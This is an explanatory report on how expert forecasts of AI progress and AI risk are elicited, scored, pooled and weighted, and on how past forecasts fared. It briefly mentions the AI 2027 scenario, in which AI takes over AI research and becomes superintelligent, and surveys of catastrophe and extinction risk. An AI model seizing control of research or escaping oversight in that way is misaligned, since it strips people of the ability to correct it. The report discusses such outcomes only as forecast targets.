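# Weighting Expert Judgment on AI Risk When AI Capabilities Keep Changing

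## What does it mean to weight experts, and what changes when the field keeps moving?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts about something uncertain. Analysts in fields such as nuclear safety and biosecurity use it when a decision is due and there is little data. Panel members nearly always disagree, so someone has to combine their answers into one, which means deciding how much each should count. Equal weighting counts every member's answer the same, while performance weighting gives more weight to members who have done better on questions with known answers.

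Estimates of AI risk rely heavily on this procedure because AI has caused no extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and the record of smaller harms is short and comes mostly from systems weaker than the current ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends elicitation because new capabilities and new ways of failing have no history to draw on. This fits the general rule in Hanea, Hemming and Nane's *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2021) that judgment should replace data only where the data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance of collecting more.

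The experts may not be good enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, says that few people know both AI development and a risk domain such as cyberattacks, and that eliciting expert judgment is expensive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that no expert has a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it has never arrived before. AGI means roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do.

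In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. These are very different events, and a policymaker who sees only the 10% cannot tell which one the experts had in mind.

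### From a question to a number

An elicitation has five steps: choose the people, ask them, score them, pool their answers and report the result. Many surveys skip the scoring.

Hanea and colleagues found that credentials and peer recommendations do not correlate with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts, so they advise choosing experts for diversity of knowledge and background instead. Between five and twelve people are enough for a plain average, since one outlier can distort the result in a smaller group and each person beyond the twelfth adds very little.

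Experts first answer in private, so that a dominant colleague cannot sway the others. Protocols differ in what happens next. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their scores on test questions, the experts never see each other's answers. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), they discuss their answers and then give a second private estimate. In SHELF, the Sheffield framework, they try to agree on a single distribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models at different levels of ability would raise the risk in a given scenario, for instance by enabling more attackers or more attempts.

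Experts usually give a probability for an event that either happens or does not, and three percentiles for a quantity, commonly the 5th, 50th and 95th. An expert who answers "2, 4 and 15 hours" thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2 hours, a 50% chance that it is below 4, and a 5% chance that it is above 15.

Bounds on the probability of a one-off event are hard to interpret. If an expert puts extinction at 5% and adds "between 2% and 10%", there is no repeated trial whose frequency could fall inside that range. Hanea and colleagues suggest asking for bounds anyway but using only the best estimate, because giving bounds may push experts to think of reasons against their own number. They acknowledge that there has been little testing of this.

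The wording of a question can substantially change experts' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents received fixed years and estimated the probability for each; their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half received fixed probabilities and estimated the years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

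The extinction questions had a similar problem. When researchers were asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they were asked about the same outcome *through human inability to control AI*, the median was 10%, even though this is only one way the outcome could happen and so cannot be more probable than the outcome itself. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

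Scoring experts requires seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. The target question, the one they care about, might be how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is by 2050, and it will not resolve in time to be useful. Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting experts unequally on any basis except past performance at similar tasks, which rules out self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts. They also note that this approach assumes performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the target question. That assumption is less secure when the field is changing quickly.

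### Scoring an answer

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives a 20% probability to each of 50 events, about ten should happen. If the expert gives a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each of 20 quantities, about 18 of the true values should fall within those ranges.

Informativeness is how concentrated an expert's stated distribution is, whether or not it turns out to be right. A range of 2 to 4 hours is more informative than a range of 1 to 40 hours. An expert who always gives very wide ranges can be well calibrated but nearly useless, so calibration alone is a poor basis for weights.

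Two common scores reward both qualities in a single number, and lower is better on each. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not.

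The Brier and log scores diverge for extreme forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score is 6.9, but it has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinite score.

Both scores are proper, which means experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. An expert who believes an event has probability q but states p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

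The same formula shows why low probabilities are hard to score. Suppose events of some type happen 2% of the time. An expert who says 5% scores worse than one who says 2% by an average of 0.0009 per question, but the standard deviation of that difference across questions is about 0.0084. It would take roughly 350 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Much of the argument about AI risk is between people who say 1% and people who say 5%, and there are not 350 resolved questions about catastrophes on which to compare them.

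### Pooling a panel

If four experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the linear pool, which is the weighted average of their probabilities, gives 12% with equal weights. The median is the midpoint between the two middle answers, 3.5%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/99, 1/49, 1/19 and 2/3. The fourth root of their product is about 1/19.3, which converts back to a probability of 4.9%.

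So the same four people yield 3.5% or 12%, depending on a choice that most readers of the final figure never hear about. The rules also differ in whose answer can move the result:

| Pooling rule | 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% | 80% in place of 40% | 0.01% in place of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 12% | 22% | 11.8% |
| Median | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 7.5% | 1.6% |

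In a linear pool, one high estimate can raise the result substantially, but making a tiny estimate even smaller barely changes it. With the geometric mean of odds, an expert who moves from 1% to 0.01% cuts the group's estimate by two thirds. The median does not change in either case, which makes it robust, but it would also stay the same if the most worried expert were certain of doom.

The weights also affect the result. In the linear pool, the combined estimate is 28.8% if the expert who estimated 40% gets a weight of 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each. It falls to 6.4% if that expert gets 0.1 and the others get 0.3 each.

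Real surveys show the same effect as the toy panel. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the general extinction question, and Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the choice of pooling rule alone more than triples the answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. With both extremes present, the geometric mean of odds is undefined unless someone drops those answers or moves them slightly away from 0% and 100%.

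Forecast dates have the same problem. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked an earlier set of respondents for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was much later, at 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none in the past.

### Three ways the landscape can shift

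Everything so far would apply to a field that stood still, but AI keeps changing. People who say that "the landscape has shifted" may mean any of three things. The outcome may have changed, so that everyone's forecast is now off in the same direction. The ranking of experts may have changed, so that the person who used to be the best no longer is. Or a judgment may be out of date because the expert has not looked at the question again. A regime shift, meaning a lasting change in how outcomes are produced, can cause all three problems at once, but each needs a different correction.

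**When the outcome moves**, the remedy is to correct the error that forecasters share. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for high accuracy on short-run questions. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for one new model.

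Reweighting the groups doesn't fix an error like that. A weighted average of 3, 3.4 and 3.5 lies between 3 and 3.5 whatever the weights are, so if the true value is 8, the pooled answer will be too low. It can help to shift or widen the pooled answer by the amount similar forecasts have missed in the past.

That correction is itself a forecast, and it can fall short too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts her January forecast of the longest horizon at 50% success for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, she judged the forecast much too conservative. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the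 size of her error was unclear. It may remain unclear, since by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure.

Agreement among forecasters does not protect against a shared error. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls. If so, asking more than a few models adds almost no information.

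When the ranking of forecasters changes, their weights should change too. Contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus show how fast a ranking can change. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero means a tie. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, a statistically significant loss. It rose to −1.25 by spring 2026 and to −0.26 that summer, which is indistinguishable from zero. Weights fitted to the 2025 results would have gone almost entirely to the professionals, with little to justify them a year later. The order had not reversed, though, and professionals still held the top four individual places.

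An expert's judgment is stale if people still use it even though the expert would change it, or should, given what has been learned since. The remedy is to ask again. The 2023 survey of AI researchers may be stale. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large-scale survey of experts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a 2024 round with results still to come. In November 2026, Kauk compared that month's language models with what researchers had thought three years earlier.

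Some expert answers go out of date faster than others. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace and colleagues' survey, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median probability of extinction stayed at 5%.

Experts who leave an old answer unrevised may no longer agree with it. Baret, Révai and colleagues, working for the OECD, had computer scientists rate what AI could do, brought them together to discuss the ratings, and invited them to revise. In the meeting, experts often explained how they would now change their judgments, but none went back to the survey to do so. LEAP, by contrast, asked its panel in summer 2025 how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale, and asked again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose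 by only 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Some individual answers changed much more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that 15% of participants raised their answers by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

The three shifts can look identical in the scores because experts do badly in each. An analyst might find in late 2026 that a 2023 panel guessed too low. The expert who came closest may deserve more weight for having seen something the others missed, or may just give high numbers to everything. Asking the whole panel again can start to separate these cases. If the new answers are accurate, the old ones were just out of date. If the new answers all miss in the same direction again once the questions resolve, the panel shares an error that new weights will do little to fix. The case for new weights is strongest when the new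 answers fall on both sides of the truth and different people than before keep coming closest.

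## How well have forecasts of AI progress and AI risk held up?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low, and long-range forecasts have usually missed by more than short-range ones. Some one-year forecasts came close, and a few well-known people predicted too much progress. Almost no forecast of an AI catastrophe has resolved. The scored forecasts span only about five years of unusually fast progress, and different people might have scored well in a slower period.

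### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered the same questions over the same four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

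By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI test results. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of reading comprehension questions on long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome:

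| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, because one surprise (language models quickly getting good at reasoning) would raise all four scores. Treating them as independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. It is safer to treat them as something closer to a single result, which favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

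The experts' advantage disappears over the full set of 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. For example, experts were less accurate than superforecasters on two climate technology questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

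On these questions, experts expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. Their success on the four AI questions could reflect insight, a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the period, or some of both, so it is unclear how much extra weight AI experts should get because of it.

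Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Educated members of the public did far worse than everyone else, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

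### Panel forecasts since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. LEAP has asked its members new questions every month since June 2025.

The first survey asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days each. The best score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the public expected 27%, 38% and 50%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports actual scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

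LEAP also asked experts for 25th and 75th percentiles, which show how much the results should have surprised them. For the end of 2025, the typical expert's range was 23.3% to 41.3%, and the outcome fell just inside it. The top of the range was 70% for 2027 and 93% for 2030. Models had passed both by September 2026, more than four years before the end of 2030. The experts made all these forecasts for the same benchmark on the same day, and they were roughly right about the next few months but far too low for the next few years.

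On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, expert forecasts fell behind even faster. From 20 November to 20 December 2025, LEAP surveyed experts about the benchmark's hardest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. However, a reader of the institute's post noted that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and a few lucky solutions could account for much of the miss.

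LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon already assumed fast progress, but one new model almost matched them before the survey closed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026, so the panel's forecasts implied it would at least double by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. On this question superforecasters expected faster progress than experts, the reverse of the XPT.

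AI companies' revenue has also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Their forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none had appeared by October 2026.

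Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts were less far off, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His ranking rests on a few closely related questions, and he graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. The ranking also fits the FrontierMath results poorly, since superforecasters were close to the experts there and well ahead of the public.

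One of Todd's own figures may also be wrong. He recalls forecasting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the question Murphy and colleagues published asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If his 32% was for the end of 2025, he missed by 8 percentage points rather than by more than 60.

His explanation of his errors is useful in either case. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although progress at the low end looks more like repeated doubling. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% may next go to 8% rather than 6%. He believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

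### Long-range dates and the mathematics of 2026

The largest miss was about open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey of AI researchers with more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026.

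AI solved another open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In early October, OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find new uses for the papers' ideas once they understand them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis using the company's internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

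A median of 2054 leaves some room for an early solution. Someone with that median who assumed a constant yearly chance would have given about a 4% probability to a solution by September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given a 7% chance of one by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted what happened.

LEAP's experts look better on a similar question. Their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040 was 60%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, where 0 is perfect. A quarter of the experts gave probabilities below 30%, for a score of at least 0.49. But the LEAP question was easier to get right, because assistance counted and the panel answered it months later. The answers also don't show whether an expert thought a solution was imminent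 or expected it in 2039.

Mathematicians were surprised too. Two days after OpenAI's October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting their responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result, which he called Quasi-Riemann, was "complete science fiction". People who send in reactions are probably more surprised than average, and these respondents had not given probabilities in advance. Still, the responses give little reason to think a panel of mathematicians would have forecast 2026 much better than the AI researchers did.

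The same events have already made one of LEAP's scenarios less plausible. In 2025 the average LEAP expert gave a 28% chance that 2030 would look most like a world of slow progress, in which AI rarely solves difficult problems and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. That description no longer fits mathematics, but the question remains open until 2030, when LEAP will settle it by polling its own members.

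Researchers' long-range dates were unstable well before this. AI Impacts ran its 2022 and 2023 surveys only fourteen months apart, yet the date for machines outperforming people fell by 13 years between them. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for full automation of labour fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Some of that may come from a change in who answered, since the survey grew from about 700 researchers at two venues to 2,778 at six. Even so, the specific date deserves little weight when it can move that much so quickly, though the direction of the change may be informative.

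### Forecasts that were close, and forecasts that were too high

Forecasters' best results come from a survey about 2025 that 421 people answered around the start of that year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the answers to the survey's five benchmark questions. The benchmarks were RE-Bench (machine learning research problems), SWE-bench Verified (real software issues), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks), OSWorld (simple computer use) and FrontierMath.

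| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking tasks attracts scrutiny.

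These forecasters had an advantage, though. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of them answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. They were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

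Survey respondents who expected human-level AI sooner forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Following AI closely enough to answer such a survey may matter more for accuracy than having a particular view of where AI will end up, but the survey had no comparison group that could test this.

Several groups forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, which turned out to be 40.7%. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a crowd of 15 people had a median forecast of 65.7%, which was far too high. The 421 survey respondents said 40%. LEAP's experts said 31%, even though they answered in the summer of 2025, with only a few months left to forecast. One likely reason for their lower forecast is that they saw a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own test, while most of the survey's respondents could see the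 24% for o3.

Short-range forecasts can also be far off. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in forecasting benchmark scores. In the first, forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by mid-2022, but the actual score was about 50%. One-year forecasts have done well when progress followed a visible trend and badly when it didn't.

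*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in February 2026 that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. For instance, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

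Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and their result depends on how they average. They got 65% by weighting each category of prediction equally. Weighting each individual prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they trust this method less. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He also notes that it described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast. Some delay was therefore to be expected.

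Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The 421 forecasters were also too low for 2025, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure, combined with the fastest growth that many of them were assuming, would have led to a forecast of $19.2 billion. The old data therefore explains some of the error, but most of it came from not expecting revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

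When LEAP began, heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel disagreed. Todd suggests a rule of thumb for the leaders' shorter-range predictions, which is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, and its hit-or-miss grading doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true a few months late from one that never does.

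Less prominent people have also overshot. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. An analyst who gave the most weight to the highest forecast would have done badly on that question, on SWE-bench Verified and on the Metaculus question.

### Forecasts about risk

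All of these results concern what AI can do or how much people use it. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and almost no forecasts of catastrophic risk have resolved.

The closest thing to a scored risk forecast comes from the 2025 survey, in which forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework before the end of the year.

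Epoch AI examined why forecasts about weapons had been too low. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and forecasters didn't expect that to happen so soon. The result is useful for judging forecasts of dangerous capabilities but much less useful for judging forecasts of harm, because a company can raise its rating without anyone having attempted an attack.

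Forecasts of capability being too low does not mean that forecasts of harm are too, because harm also depends on how people use the systems and how well defences work. Forecasts of society's response have sometimes been too high. The same respondents who underestimated revenue by half expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so it does not clearly indicate whose risk estimates to trust.

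A few forecasts of catastrophe will resolve soon enough to be useful. The survey of 272 experts, for example, includes five-year chances of 10% or more for 18 kinds of AI risk. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of five years without any such catastrophe would be only 15%, so a quiet five years would count against the panel. But if all 18 depended on the same underlying failure, that chance would be 90%, and a quiet five years would reveal very little. Scoring these forecasts properly would require knowing how the experts thought the risks were connected.

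The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

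## Who should be on the panel, and should AI forecasters be among them?

The forecasts resolved so far don't show which kind of expert to trust on AI risk, so organisers have to choose panel members on other grounds. The organisers of three recent panels chose very differently, and each panel left out people whose answers might have changed the result.

### How three panels chose their members

LEAP's organisers wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Murphy and colleagues found them through citation counts, top-rated conference papers, well-funded AI companies and policy institutes. Invitees could also recommend others, who had to meet one of the same criteria or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for PhD students and postgraduate researchers).

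These rules select for prominence, which suits a survey of what leading experts think, but Hanea and colleagues found that credentials were a poor guide to good judgment. The rules also favour knowledge of AI over knowledge of the harm it might do. LEAP has no separate group for specialists in cyberattacks, epidemics or political instability. Yet its ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about mass-casualty catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and democratic backsliding.

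Most experts on LEAP's lists never took part. The participation rate was 11% in policy (96 of 881 people), 8.5% in computer science, 8.5% in economics, and 3.5% in industry (57 of 1,640). The organisers also invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 joined.

Low participation skews a panel if people with a particular view are more willing to join. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI catastrophes is common, made up 14% of LEAP's invitees but 28% of its respondents. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

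LEAP corrects for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones until the sample resembles the original list in age, experience, lab employment, ties to effective altruism and several other respects. The headline results barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But if lab employees who answer surveys think differently from those who don't, giving more weight to those who answer won't add the missing views.

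The correction also has a drawback for questions about catastrophe. LEAP's definition of ties to effective altruism is deliberately broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. Reweighting cut this group's share from 28% to 12%. That hardly matters for forecasts of electricity use, but it gives people who study extinction risk professionally less influence over forecasts of extinction.

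The 272 experts in the Delphi study came from a wider range of jobs. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists corporate risk practitioners, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers among the participants. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that they came from 37 countries. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those within their own expertise.

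Specialists are worth asking about the risks they study, but they may overrate those risks, since few people build a career on a risk they consider negligible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, however, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth when the relevant specialists rated severity. This one result is only a hint that specialists can be less worried than other experts, because the two questions differ.

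*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, estimated how much AI helps cyberattackers. Its panel, the smallest of the three, had nine cybersecurity experts. For one of the study's nine scenarios, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

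A panel of cybersecurity experts includes people who know how attacks work, but not people who build AI models or measure economic losses. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Some of that is unavoidable because quantities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. But an insurer might also have known more about the damage than they did.

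The choice of panel might explain part of the gap between published estimates. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, while LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, while LEAP's threshold was the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. No one can tell how much of the gap comes from who answered unless both panels are asked the same question.

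### Knowing AI and knowing the harm

A panel made up only of AI specialists, or only of specialists in the harm AI might cause, can badly misjudge the subject it doesn't know. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

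The specialists expected these abilities to arrive in 2030 at the earliest, but according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, models already had some of them. The specialists may well have been right that such abilities would multiply the risk by five, but their 0.3% estimate was based on an outdated picture of AI. The generalist forecasters made the same mistake, so giving them more weight would not have corrected it.

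A better design is to ask each group only about what it knows. Suppose AI specialists think there is a 60% chance that models will have the abilities by a given year, and biologists put the annual risk at 1.5% with the abilities and 0.3% without them. The combined risk is 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.3%, or about 1%. If models gain the abilities early, only the 60% needs to change. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they gave cybersecurity experts an AI test score and asked what would follow from it.

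Staff at AI companies pose a different problem, because they have the best access to current systems but also commercial reasons to exaggerate what their products can do and to play down the dangers. Early access can be very valuable. News of OpenAI's o3 gave most respondents to the 2025 survey an advantage, and people inside the company would have had that news sooner.

LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, which give forecasters a reason to be honest about next year's benchmark scores. Prizes do much less to encourage honest forecasts about a catastrophe by 2050, because forecasters would have to wait decades for the payout, and a bad enough catastrophe would prevent it.

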